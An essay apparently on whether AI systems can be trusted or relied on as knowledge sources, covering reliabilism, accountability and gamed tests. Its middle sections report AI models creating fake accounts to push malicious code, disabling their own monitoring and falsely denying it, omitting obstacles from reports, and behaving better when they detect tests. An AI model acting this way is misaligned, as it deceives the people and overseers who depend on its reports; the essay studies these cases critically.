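The French physicist René Blondlot cared a great deal about his work. In 1903 he announced a new kind of radiation, which he called N-rays after his city, Nancy. He detected them by watching for slight changes in the brightness of a faint light in a dark room. Dozens of other scientists reported seeing the effect. In 1904 the American physicist Robert Wood visited the laboratory and, during a demonstration, secretly removed the prism that was supposed to spread the rays into a spectrum. Blondlot went on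 reporting the spectrum. N-rays do not exist, but there is little reason to doubt that he was sincere.

Smith would say that Blondlot cared in the wrong way. Judgment in Smith's sense has to be fair and open-minded as well as committed, a combination he called a "dispassionate passion". Someone who cares about finding the right answer, whatever it is, does have an advantage over someone who cares about a particular answer. But the two kinds of caring are hard to tell apart, even in oneself, and Blondlot would surely have said that he cared about the truth.

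Machines can produce similar distortions without caring about anything. The shopping assistant told its customers what they wanted to hear because its training had rewarded their satisfaction. A flattering friend and a flattering model both go wrong because something other than the facts determines what they say. Wood's test would work on either, since he only had to remove the prism and compare the reports, and didn't need to know how much Blondlot cared.

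## Aims that can make a system's outputs misleading

Robert Wood discredited N-rays by secretly removing a prism from René Blondlot's apparatus, after which Blondlot still reported a spectrum. The test worked because Blondlot was not trying to fool him. A fraud would have watched the prism and stopped reporting a spectrum once it was gone. According to one thesis, an output deserves trust only if its producer is conscious, has intentions or cares, because these properties protect the reader. Intentions do let a source look after its listener, as when a warden mentions that a spring is dry, but they also let it mislead in ways that a thermometer cannot.

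A system has an aim, as the term is used here, if it selects its outputs according to whether they bring about some result. It can do this without wanting the result, as a chess program does when it plays for checkmate. A faulty thermometer has no aim, so its readings are just as wrong when someone holds a second thermometer beside it, and an inspector who sampled them would find the fault. A warden who would lose guests if they learned that his spring was polluted might tell everyone except the health inspector that it is safe, so the inspector would find nothing wrong by questioning him.

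### Four ways to mislead a hiker

If the spring is polluted and the hiker is told that it is safe, the cause may be a simple error. The source's answers depend on the facts, but a clerk, for instance, may have swapped the names of two springs in a laboratory report. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during security tests. Each case began with false information. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. To the extent that the false information explains what the models did, correct information would have prevented it.

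A source that is indifferent to the truth doesn't use the facts when it answers. For example, if a guest says yes to a question only so that he can get back to his book, giving him a better laboratory report would not improve his answer.

A system can also learn to produce whatever gets a high score. Suppose a hiking app's developers train its model on the ratings users give right after reading a reply. When a hiker asks whether water is safe to drink, "Yes, it's safe" will get higher ratings than "No, the next water is two hours away", and hikers who fall ill won't do so until the next day, after they have rated the reply. The model will therefore learn to say that water is safe even when it isn't.

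The warden deliberately deceives the hiker. He knows the spring is polluted, but he tells her the water is safe because he wants her to believe it. If he notices a water-testing kit in her rucksack, he will say something else. Deception of this kind requires a representation of the truth, an estimate of what the listener will believe, and words chosen to serve the speaker's aim by keeping her from believing the truth. A machine might have all of these without having any experience. Researchers could look for them by varying what the listener can check, because a deceiver would shift its falsehoods to claims she cannot check, while a thermometer's errors would stay the same.

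Real cases can fall between these. The shopping assistant that learned to please its customers still assigned fairly accurate probabilities to the facts, so it met the first condition for deception. But the experiment did not show that it chose its claims by estimating what customers would believe.

### What a gamed test is worth

In the earlier calculation, 95 percent of true hypotheses and 2 percent of false ones passed the test, and a pass raised a hypothesis with a 1 in 10 chance of being true to about 0.84. The 2 percent describes ordinary false hypotheses, which nobody has selected for their ability to pass. A system that searches for outputs that pass will tend to find the false hypotheses that exploit whatever the test overlooks. If its false hypotheses pass 40 percent of the time, the likelihood ratio falls from 47.5 to 0.95 / 0.40, or about 2.4, and

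odds after the test = 1/9 × 2.375 ≈ 0.264

which is a probability of about 0.21. Out of 10,000 hypotheses, the same 950 true ones pass, but 3,600 false ones now pass with them instead of 180. A reader who doesn't know about the search will go on believing each pass to degree 0.84, and nearly four in five of those hypotheses will be false.

Very little searching can do this much damage. If each run of the test has an independent 2 percent chance of passing a false hypothesis, a program that repeats the test up to 25 times and reports only a pass will report a false hypothesis as passing with probability 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 40 percent. True hypotheses would then pass nearly every time, but that raises the final probability only to 0.22. Such a program is a loop with a counter that has no opinion about the hypothesis, and hardly anyone would call it conscious.

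Natural selection has produced deceptive appearances in much the same way. Some orchids have flowers that look and smell so much like female bees that males try to mate with them and carry pollen from plant to plant. The orchids don't intend to deceive the bees. The resemblance evolved because plants whose flowers happened to be a little more like bees left more descendants.

A second test restores much of the lost confidence if the system has had no chance to search for outputs that pass it. A pass on an independent test with the original error rates raises the probability from 0.21 to 0.93. If the system has gamed the second test as thoroughly as the first, a pass raises the probability only to 0.39, and it would take passes on five independent gamed tests to provide stronger evidence than a pass on one ungamed test. Laboratories therefore have good reason to withhold some tests from the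 systems they evaluate.

If a test rejects every false output, none will pass however many outputs a system tries. Mathematicians can therefore let a system submit any number of attempted proofs to a sound proof checker. Hardly any test outside mathematics is nearly as reliable.

### Tao's cancer treatment

Terence Tao gave a medical version of the problem in a public lecture at Caltech on 9 October 2026, whose slides he published with *Math 2.0* (2026). According to 文婷's Chinese report on the lecture, *陶哲轩：数学2.0时代已至* (2026), Tao imagines that you ask an advanced AI system to find a cancer treatment that can pass a phase 3 trial, the large trial that usually comes before approval. The system proposes a mixture of unknown chemicals. A model predicts that the mixture will kill cancer cells, Lean verifies the result, and the mixture passes the trial. Nobody knows how the system found the mixture,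 or whether it is a real treatment or exploits a loophole in the trial. Tao asks whether, before being injected, you would want at least one cancer specialist to understand how the mixture works, or one mathematician to understand the reasoning, or one scientist to understand the system.

*Verification Is Not Knowledge* (Hullman, 2026) reports that critics replied that a patient with stage 4 cancer would of course welcome the treatment. Hullman, a computer scientist, thinks the key issue is that the system may have exploited a weakness in the trial. The wording supports her, because the request was for a treatment that can pass the trial. A system could do exactly what people asked without helping any patients.

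The room for a loophole depends on what the trial measures. Counting the patients still alive after five years leaves little room, because patients want to stay alive, though a treatment might still do harm after the trial ends. If the trial measures whether tumours shrink on a scan, a mixture could shrink them without anyone living longer. Verification in Lean would not rule this out, because it shows at most that the prediction follows from a mathematical description of the cell, which may leave something out.

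The critics are right about some patients. Suppose, using the figures from the gamed test, that the treatment has a 0.84 chance of working if the system did not search for loopholes and a 0.21 chance if it did. Someone with no other treatment might reasonably accept it even at 0.21 if the side effects were bearable. But a patient whose existing treatment works half the time, with the same benefit when it does, should switch only if the chance is 0.84. She needs to know whether the system searched for loopholes, and the trial result looks the same either way.

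A specialist who understood how the mixture works could help her, because his explanation would be a further test of it. If he found that it blocks an enzyme the tumour needs, he would have evidence which the system probably had not used in its search. But doctors have also had convincing explanations for treatments that did not work, so a second trial with a different measure of success might be as useful as an explanation. Neither the explanation nor the trial requires the system to be conscious, and a conscious system that had searched in the same way would leave the patient with the same 0.21.

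Tao also asks AI companies to publish their failures and the computing power they used, not only selected successes. A reader who knew that a program had run a test 25 times could correct for the repetition. Tao sees a related problem in mathematics, where he regards solving open problems as a proxy for more valuable long-term goals. In his view, the proxy was largely accurate while proofs were scarce, but optimising it blindly has become harmful now that AI systems produce proofs in abundance.

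### Claude Mythos 5 in a security test

The most serious evidence from 2026 of a system misleading people in pursuit of a goal comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. In July, it set several models a security challenge in which they had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The models had access to the real internet, and AISI had switched off some of the usual safety filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its own model, Claude Mythos 5, did so in 9 of 43 runs, or 21 percent, compared with about 1 percent for the other models combined.

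In the worst case AISI (2026) describes, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer did not accept the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic calling the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Fake accounts make one source look like several. A maintainer who hears the same opinion from three strangers will normally treat it as three pieces of evidence, but here it would have been one at most.

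Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, and gave invalid justifications. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar but less pronounced results in models from other companies. AISI adds that telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real person with no part in the test did not lower the rate of attacks.

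Plain error therefore explains this case less well than the four incidents Anthropic described in September, where the models had received false information, but it is not quite ruled out. The model may have taken the statement that the target was real as part of the exercise. A direct question may also bring up considerations that play no part in the model's work on a task, just as people use their phones while driving even though they say it is dangerous.

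Whatever explains the gap, users should not assume that a model that gives a sound answer about harm will act accordingly. Its answers and its actions during a long task are different kinds of output, and each needs its own record. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that the invalid justifications also make it harder to supervise a model by reading its reasoning. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the victims as simulated.

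### A false denial and missing obstacles

In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*). One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation. The denial is more troubling than an ordinary mistake because people checking what an agent has done often start by asking it.

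A system can also mislead people by leaving something out. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) compared two new models with their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, which examine whether models behave as people intend, and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

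Users treat a report without a warning as evidence that the task went well, but this evidence is weaker if the model sometimes omits obstacles. Suppose one task in ten meets an obstacle. If a model mentions 90 percent of obstacles, there is about a 1 percent chance that a report without a warning left one out. If it mentions only half, the chance is about 5 percent, even though every sentence in the report may be true. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. In many cases, then, the models could evidently report an obstacle but did not do so without the extra instructions.

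### Intent, persistence or training

These incidents have at least three rival explanations. The first is that the systems deceive on purpose, meaning that they choose what to say because a false belief in the listener would serve their aim. The fake accounts fit this explanation best, since they could pressure the maintainer only if the maintainer believed they were real people.

A milder explanation is over-persistence, where a system keeps working towards the user's goal after it should have stopped. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) describes a model that worked for long periods and led to the disproof of a conjecture of Paul Erdős in geometry. OpenAI said that the persistence that made this possible also gave the model more opportunities to do things users had not wanted, and monitoring revealed behaviour that its earlier tests had missed. OpenAI has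 also found that its models are worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so a system may exceed a limit partly because the limit no longer influences its choices. The AISI incident partly fits this explanation. According to the security news site Cyber Daily, AISI had set up the challenge incorrectly, with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more transgressive methods.

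The remaining explanation is that the systems learned to exploit how they were graded. If graders gave more points to reports of finished work than to reports of a missing file, training would have favoured silence about missing files, even if the model did not represent anyone's beliefs. This fits the omissions well, but nobody has shown that it caused them. The explanations are also compatible, since a system rewarded for finishing tasks could become persistent and learn to hide its failures.

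Users usually have a record of a system's performance in circumstances somewhat different from their own. It then matters a good deal which explanation of its misleading reports is right, because the explanation affects where they should expect false reports. It makes no difference to a user who knows how often the system misleads people in exactly her circumstances. If 10 percent of its reports on tasks like hers are false, she should be 90 percent confident in the next one.

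Suppose 10 percent of a system's reports are false. If persistence is the cause, the rate might be 2 percent on straightforward tasks and 42 percent on the one task in five that meets an obstacle. Users could then rely on the system for easy work and check the hard work. If the system deceives on purpose and expects users to check half its tasks, it might mislead them in 1 percent of those tasks and 19 percent of the rest. Users who judged it only by the tasks they had checked would find an error rate of 1 percent and miss the overall rate of 10 percent. If the system learned to game its grades, false reports should be common wherever the graders could not see mistakes, and users who can see what the graders missed would find those reports with ordinary spot checks.

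The hiker has little reason to worry about persistence, because her question is short and answering it involves no obstacle to get around. Getting her to drink polluted water would also serve no obvious aim of the system's. She has more reason to worry about learned gaming, as in the hiking app.

Developers can reduce such behaviour, though it is hard to measure by how much. OpenAI built a test of whether models stay within their limits when a task is hard or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without safeguards, overstepped them in 48 percent of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. If a test of this kind had 100 independent cases, a model that oversteps 3 percent of the time would still have about a 5 percent chance of not overstepping in any of them. More cases would reduce that uncertainty, but only for circumstances like those in the test.

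AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less than Mythos 5 and more often said that they were being tested. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Awareness in this sense doesn't require experience. The model only has to pick up signs of a test and behave differently because of them. A model that misled people only when it saw no signs of a test would pass every test it recognized, so evaluators would need tests that it couldn't tell apart from ordinary use.

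## Reliability, accountability and the difference between reliance and trust

A model that behaves well only when it detects a test is less reliable than it appears in tests. Some philosophers hold that people could not properly trust even a perfectly reliable model, because trust in the demanding sense requires more than reliance. If they are right, the hiker may have good reason to rely on the system when she drinks from the spring, but still be mistaken to trust it. Whether this should worry her depends on what trust adds to reliance.

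### Goodwill, commitment and unquestioning trust

Annette Baier argued in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that to trust people is to rely on their goodwill, which is why they can betray us. In her example, the philosopher Immanuel Kant's neighbours set their clocks by his daily walk. They relied only on his regular habits, so if he had slept in, he would have disappointed them but not betrayed them.

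Richard Holton objected that relying on someone's goodwill isn't enough for trust, because a confidence trickster relies on his victim to pity him and hand over her money, but doesn't trust her. Goodwill seems unnecessary too, since a patient can trust a surgeon who dislikes her. In *Trust, Distrust and Commitment* (2014), Katherine Hawley replaced goodwill with commitment. On her account, you trust someone to do something if you believe they have a commitment to do it and you rely on them to keep that commitment. The surgeon has such a commitment whatever she feels about the patient. But if a colleague always brings too much lunch to work and you get used to eating the leftovers, you are relying on her without trusting her, because she would break no commitment to you by finishing her lunch.

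A language model probably cannot commit itself to anything. Karnatak and colleagues describe an account by Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp that fits machines better because it starts from a thing's function. On this account, an AI system is trustworthy if it has a strong enough disposition to meet the obligations that come with its function. For example, a smoke alarm ought to sound when there is smoke, even though it has made no commitment to do so.

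C. Thi Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022) argues that people can trust objects, in the sense of relying on them without asking whether they will fail. A climber who trusts her rope stops thinking about it and attends to the rock. People could hardly get through a day if they questioned everything they depended on. They can have this attitude towards a language model as easily as towards a rope, whether or not it is justified. The attitude also calls for better evidence than ordinary reliance does. A hiker who relies on a model's reply that spring water is safe will reconsider if she sees sheep above the spring, but one who has stopped asking questions may not look for them.

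### Scientists and their colleagues

John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that scientists have to trust one another. One of his examples is a physics paper with 99 authors. The experiment took more work than one person could do in a lifetime, and its parts required different kinds of expertise, so each author had to take much of the evidence from colleagues. In *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), Hardwig concluded that scientific knowledge depends partly on scientists' characters. A physicist who accepts a colleague's figure needs reason to think that the colleague is honest, competent, careful and aware of the limits of his own expertise.

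Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, sees a difficulty for scientists who use opaque AI systems. On the view of science that grew out of Hardwig's work, scientists need to trust people who can take responsibility for their contributions, and mere reliance is not enough. If nobody can follow what a program did, it is unclear who could take responsibility for its results.

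Her colleague's character matters to the physicist largely because it is evidence that his figure is right. It is valuable evidence, since a careless or invented measurement can look just like a good one. But if she had compared 200 of his earlier figures with other laboratories' measurements and found them accurate, that record would support his new figure even if she knew nothing about his character. Hardwig could answer that she has to take the other laboratories' measurements on trust. Likewise, if the hiker learns that the system classified 98 of 100 springs correctly, she has to trust that somebody tested the water and reported the results honestly. Hardwig is right that the hiker depends on trustworthy people at some point, but they can be the people who tested the water, and the system need not be like them.

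### The rope and the hand

Giubilini, in *It is not about AI, it is about humans*, sets out the case that people can rely on AI systems but can neither trust nor distrust them. He borrows an example from Holton. A climber can get to the top of a rock by pulling on a rope or by taking a friend's hand. Even if she thinks the two equally reliable, she has additional reasons to take the hand, and only the friend could let her down in the sense that involves betrayal. The argument runs as follows:

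1. To trust someone, you must be ready to feel betrayed, or at least let down, if they fail you.
2. It makes sense to feel this only towards something that is responsible for what it does.
3. Only autonomous and conscious agents are responsible for what they do.
4. AI systems are tools and not agents of this kind.
5. Therefore, it makes no sense to trust AI systems.

Giubilini concedes that the conclusion depends on premise 4, and he expects that people will never agree on the definitions of autonomy and consciousness needed to settle that premise. He also considers Mariarosaria Taddeo's rival account, in which one software agent trusts another if the other's past success rate is above a threshold, but he thinks this changes the meaning of "trust". He says he can use physics to work out whether a rope will hold him, but he cannot calculate whether a friend will be willing to make the effort.

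That last claim is too strong. If the friend has pulled the climber up fifty times, he has good evidence that she will do so again. Giubilini is right, though, that the climber has reasons to take the hand that he doesn't have for using the rope. Taking it may strengthen the friendship or avoid insulting his friend. But these reasons don't make a fall less likely. The example assumes that the rope and the hand are equally reliable, so he is as justified in believing that the rope will hold as that his friend will.

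So even if Giubilini's argument succeeds, the hiker can learn from the system whether the water is safe, because knowledge requires only good grounds for relying on the reply. But if the reply is wrong, she has nobody to blame, and perhaps nobody who would put things right.

### Reliabilism for processes nobody can follow

According to reliabilism, a belief's justification depends on the reliability of the process that produced it, so she could have such grounds without seeing inside the system. Alvin Goldman, who set out his version in 1979, wanted to explain when a belief is justified without using words like "justified" or "rational" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Reliabilist Epistemology*). *Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) illustrates the idea with Goldman's espresso machine. A good cup today makes a good cup tomorrow more likely if it came from a reliable machine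 than if an unreliable one produced it by luck.

Durán and Formanek apply Goldman's theory to computer simulations. These are often opaque in a strong sense defined by the philosopher Paul Humphreys, in that human beings, with their limited time and memory, could not know every step that matters. Durán and Formanek argue that researchers can still be justified in believing the results, because the reliable process can be the simulation itself. Researchers then need evidence that the simulation is reliable, but do not have to survey its steps. Goldman's theory does not require a person to know that the process is reliable, whereas Durán and Formanek expect researchers to give reasons for thinking that their tests of a simulation are good tests. They admit that they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends.

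They describe four sources of evidence. One is to verify that the program solves its equations correctly and to validate its results against measurements. Another is robustness analysis, in which researchers build different models and see which results stay the same. Marco Ajelli and colleagues did this with two simulations of an influenza epidemic in Italy. One represented people individually, while the other divided the population into regions linked by travel. Both predicted nearly the same peak time, but the regional simulation put the share of people infected 5 to 10 percent higher because it assumed that people within a region mix evenly. Researchers therefore have better support for the epidemic's timing than for its size. But the agreement cannot reveal a mistake in the starting conditions, because both simulations used the same ones.

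The other two sources are the history of a technique's successes and failures, and the judgment of experts. Durán and Formanek consider expert judgment weak on its own because it can be idiosyncratic, but fields such as climate science have to rely on it more because data for validation are scarce.

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2024) extends the account from simulations to algorithms in general. The account fits language models less closely. The hiker's system does not solve equations about springs, so there is little to verify, and she must rely mainly on validation and the system's track record. It would also help her to know how uncertain each reply is. In *How Science Works*, Highfield (2026) reports that Peter Coveney and Wouter Edeling have found a way to estimate how uncertainty about the strengths of a neural network's connections affects some of its predictions, though nobody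 has yet shown that the method detects a chatbot's false statements.

### When a record stops applying

A good record can be enough reason on its own to believe an AI system's predictions. In *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, Beisbart (2026) says that the successes of AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, seem to justify believing that its next prediction will be true or an excellent approximation. Comparisons with data show that a high fraction of its predictions are highly accurate.

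But a system's track record is evidence only about the kinds of prediction it covers. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) cites a 2025 analysis of 74 structures from a large family of receptors in cell membranes. AlphaFold 3 predicted the receptors' overall shape accurately but often misplaced the small molecules that bind to them. A chemist designing a drug needs to know where the molecule binds, so the program's record on overall shape could mislead her.

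The hiker could make the same mistake. Suppose that 95 of the 100 springs in the system's record are in pasture and the other 5 are below old mines, where metals can get into the water. The system classified all 95 pasture springs correctly but only 3 of the 5 below mines, so its overall record is still 98 percent. If her spring is below a mine, she should give much more weight to the 3 out of 5 than to the 98 percent. Five cases are too few to establish a rate, so she should probably carry water.

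Philosophers call this the generality problem for reliabilism. The same reply can be described as the result of answering questions, answering questions about springs, or answering questions about springs below mines, and each of these processes has its own success rate. Reliabilists disagree about which rate determines whether a belief is justified. In practice, the hiker should use the narrowest description that makes a difference to the answer and for which she has enough data. Durán and Formanek similarly warn against taking a method that has worked in one field and using it in a completely different one.

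Knowing how a system reaches its answers may help people predict where its past accuracy will stop being a good guide. This is the best reason to study the system's reasoning even when its answers are usually right.

### Agents that ignore their evidence

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) examines the reasoning of AI agents in more than 25,000 runs across eight scientific domains. Some tasks followed a known procedure, such as simulating a molecule. Others required the agent to form and test hypotheses. In one of these, the agent had to identify the metals dissolved in a simulated solution by adding reagents and doing flame tests, with a limited amount of liquid.

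The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They ran each one in two kinds of scaffold, which are programs that pass the model's requests to tools and return the results. Differences in the models' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4 percent of the variation in success that the researchers could explain, and the choice of scaffold accounted for 1.5 percent.

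To see how the agents reasoned, the researchers sampled the agents' written records, called traces. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label each step as, for instance, a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence or an update, and then mark how the steps were connected. The table shows how often certain patterns occurred.

| Pattern | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| The agent gathered a result and went on without using it | 68% |
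| The agent stated a hypothesis without designing a test for it | 53% |
| The agent never updated a belief | 71% |
| The agent revised a belief because evidence refuted it | 26% |
| The agent used several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% |

The model that labelled the traces was also one of the three under test, which is a reason for caution. Ríos-García and colleagues compared its labels with those of human experts on 25 traces and found 95.7 percent agreement, slightly higher than the 92.6 percent between the experts. But an expert had first revised the model's instructions until its labels matched the expert's own reading, which partly explains the high agreement.

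The 68 percent is the share of runs in which an agent ignored evidence at least once, not the share of evidence that agents ignored. If an agent gathered 20 results and had an independent 5.5 percent chance of ignoring each one, it would ignore at least one in about 68 percent of its runs (1 − 0.945²⁰). A run without a refutation is not necessarily bad, because an agent whose first hypothesis is correct has nothing to refute. Figures for human chemists doing the same tasks would make it easier to judge how bad the agents' percentages are.

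The percentages describe models from 2024 and 2025 and may be out of date, because OpenAI and Anthropic have since released much stronger models, including the GPT-6.2 that designed the proteins. But the problem may persist, because the better of the three models knew more and carried out procedures more accurately, yet the structure of their reasoning was much the same.

### Whether a poor process can justify its results

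Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that, until developers train models to reason well, the process that generated these agents' results cannot justify them. They hold that whether knowledge is justified depends on how someone reached it. The argument can be put like this:

1. A process justifies its results only if it follows the norms of scientific reasoning, such as testing hypotheses and revising them when the evidence goes against them.
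2. The agents' reasoning usually does not follow these norms.
3. Therefore, the agents' reasoning does not justify their results.

A reliabilist would reject premise 1 and ask how often the results are right. The study's own figures support this reply. Agents ignored evidence most often in tasks with a known procedure, in 82 percent of traces, compared with 60 percent in tasks that required hypotheses. Yet they did far better on the procedural tasks, and the best combinations of model and scaffold scored almost perfectly when the instructions were detailed. In such tasks an agent can apparently overlook some of its results and still be reliable, perhaps because the procedure leads to the right answer.

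On the harder tasks, the success rates alone were low enough to justify distrust. In the most difficult versions of the chemical analysis and molecular structure tasks, even the best combination scored below 60 percent. The chance that an agent would succeed in all of four to six attempts fell below 5 percent. Ríos-García and colleagues say that judging agents by outcomes cannot detect the failures in their reasoning. That is true of a single correct answer, but someone who repeated the task a few times would soon see that the agent was unreliable.

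The conclusion also applies only to justification that comes from the agent's own process. In another task, an agent has to infer a hidden network of resistors from the resistance between pairs of points. Even if the agent ignores half of its readings, anyone can calculate the resistances that its proposed network would produce and compare them with all the readings. A close match is good evidence for the proposal, however carelessly the agent arrived at it.

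Their strongest argument is that if an agent reaches a correct answer while ignoring contrary evidence, nobody knows how reliable it will be on new problems. This is right when people have no other evidence about how it will perform on them. A chemist who notices that an agent never revises its first guess can predict that it will do badly on problems where first guesses tend to be wrong, even before it has a record on them. She could not predict this from its past scores alone.

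### Virtuous behaviour without belief

Marchal and colleagues propose three conditions for trusting an AI system as a source of knowledge, which cover both outcomes and reasoning. The system must be competent, which for them includes keeping up with changes. If it learns that there is a new pope, for instance, it should also revise its claims about anything that depends on who the pope is. They want people to agree on minimum levels of competence for each field before developers release a system widely.

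They also require falsifiability. A system should be able to give the evidence for a claim and the conditions under which it would no longer hold, so that others can show it to be wrong. If the hiker's system said that its answer assumed there was no livestock uphill, she would know what to look for. However, Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that models sometimes write a plausible justification for a conclusion that other factors had already fixed. This matters less if the hiker can check the stated condition herself, since sheep above the spring are a reason for doubt whether or not the system took them into account.

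Their remaining condition is virtuous behaviour, such as truthfulness, honesty about the limits of one's knowledge, and readiness to revise a belief. They hold that a system that reliably behaves this way does the same job as a virtuous person "regardless of their internal states". They do not think that current models meet this condition, since the models pursue accuracy mainly because training rewards it, and seldom look for evidence against their own conclusions.

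*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* rejects this whole approach. It describes text generation as a random walk through a network of words, in which continuations are distinguished by how likely they are and not by whether they are true. The paper calls the substitution of plausible wording for evaluation "Epistemia" and considers it harmful whatever the error rate. It adds that users come to feel they know something without having judged it.

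This objection makes one claim about machines and another about their users. The first does not follow from the description of the walk. If training makes true statements on some subject more probable than false ones, the probabilities carry information about what is true. The paper also holds that people can withhold judgment while a language model must always produce an answer. A model does have to produce some text, but developers can train it to write "I don't know". The paper claims that no signal of confidence lies behind such words. That is an empirical claim, and the evidence that models' internal probabilities often track the facts counts against it.

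The claim about users is more persuasive. A person who receives one finished answer, with no sign of where sources conflict, has less reason to think than one who has to compare several documents. But people who accept a doctor's diagnosis or a colleague's measurement don't evaluate the evidence themselves either, and Hardwig's example of the physicists shows that people would know very little if they had to. Passivity is harmful when people fail to check claims they could and should have checked, which can happen with human experts as well as machines.

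The two papers agree more on what researchers should measure. *Epistemological Fault Lines* recommends testing whether a system expresses uncertainty at the right times, whether its conclusions respond to causes and not just associations, whether it copes when familiar patterns no longer hold, and whether it declines to answer when it should. A system could pass all these tests, and Marchal and colleagues would presumably count that in its favour. Defenders of the objection would then have to say that the system still evaluates nothing. That might be true in their sense of "evaluates", but the hiker would have very good grounds for relying on the system.

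### Someone to answer for the claim

Hullman argues that science needs more than correct results because somebody must be accountable for them. By this she means being answerable for a claim and able to explain its basis and respond to challenges. She mentions papers whose human authors seem unlikely to have the expertise to understand what they have submitted. If such a paper is wrong, she says, there is "no one to consult". She connects the neglect of accountability with a Cold War-era "value-free ideal" that ethical and social values should play no part in judging what the evidence shows.

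A reader could accept that ideal and still want accountability, because it helps people find mistakes. Suppose that two sources each publish 100 claims, of which 5 are false. Only the first has somebody who answers questions and withdraws claims that fail, and within a year that person has withdrawn 4 of the 5 false claims. On the day of publication, a claim from either source has a 95 percent chance of being true. A year later, about 1 percent of the first source's remaining claims are false, compared with 5 percent of the second's. Hullman's argument is therefore strongest for science as a lasting body of knowledge, and weaker for a hiker who has to decide this afternoon whether to drink.

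Mo explains why accountability seems to work better with people. Scientists lose their reputations when they give bad explanations, their colleagues can exclude them for misconduct, and others can question them and expect careful answers. Mo holds that AI agents have no reputation to protect and suffer no sanctions, and that their answers may not reflect how they reached a result. Some philosophers think that a speaker must be open to sanctions even to make an assertion. But these pressures on scientists are far from sufficient. Mo cites a 2015 project that repeated psychology studies and got statistically significant results in only 36 percent of them.

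She proposes a technical substitute, in which research tools automatically record what an agent did, which data it used and what it concluded from them. Some evidence supports the use of such records. Luo and colleagues examined two systems that write research papers automatically and found faults such as choosing favourable data sets and letting test data leak into training. They needed the logs and code to detect these faults, which readers of the finished papers could easily have missed.

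*Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review* (Hullman, 2026) argues that automated checks for things like reproducibility can help human reviewers but should not decide by themselves which science is good. A study can give the same result every time and still measure the wrong thing, and someone has to notice this and be willing to say so.

### Developers, users and institutions

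If a machine cannot answer for its claims, perhaps the people who use it can. Most rules for scientific publishing assume so. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, argues that AI agents cannot be authors because nobody can hold them morally responsible. The scientists who use them must supervise them, disclose what the agents contributed, and answer questions about the work. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Back to Basics* (2026) proposes that authors declare full responsibility for all the data, analyses and interpretations in a paper.

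Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, agrees that AI systems cannot be answerable for papers but denies that an author must be answerable. Hardwig's example supports him, since none of the 99 physicists could have answered for every part of their paper. But they could direct a question about any part to the colleague who had done it, and there may be no such colleague if an AI agent did the work.

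O'Driscoll and McGreal (2026), in *Determining Accountability in AI-Assisted Scholarship*, use the sociologist Erving Goffman's distinction between the person who speaks the words, the person who chooses them and the person whose position they express. When a spokeswoman reads out a president's statement, a speechwriter may have chosen the words, but the position is the president's. A language model can similarly choose the words of a paper while a scientist takes responsibility for its claims. She can answer for a claim she didn't write, but she has to understand it well enough to defend or withdraw it.

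Users often lack that understanding. In April 2024 the US Federation of State Medical Boards declared that physicians are ultimately responsible for their use of AI and should be accountable for any harm. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) cites a growing body of research suggesting that physicians frequently miss errors in medical information from AI systems. A patient can still complain to the physician or sue her, and the prospect may make her more careful. But her signature on a diagnosis adds little evidence that it is correct if she could not have recognised a wrong one.

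Developers know more about the system than its users do and can correct a fault for all of them at once. They can also publish error rates, investigate complaints and compensate people whom the system harms. But they usually can't defend a particular claim well, since a company's engineers know no more about a mountain spring than a hiker does. What they know about the system's training and tests helps show how reliable it is in general, but someone with local knowledge has to supply the rest of the evidence for a particular claim.

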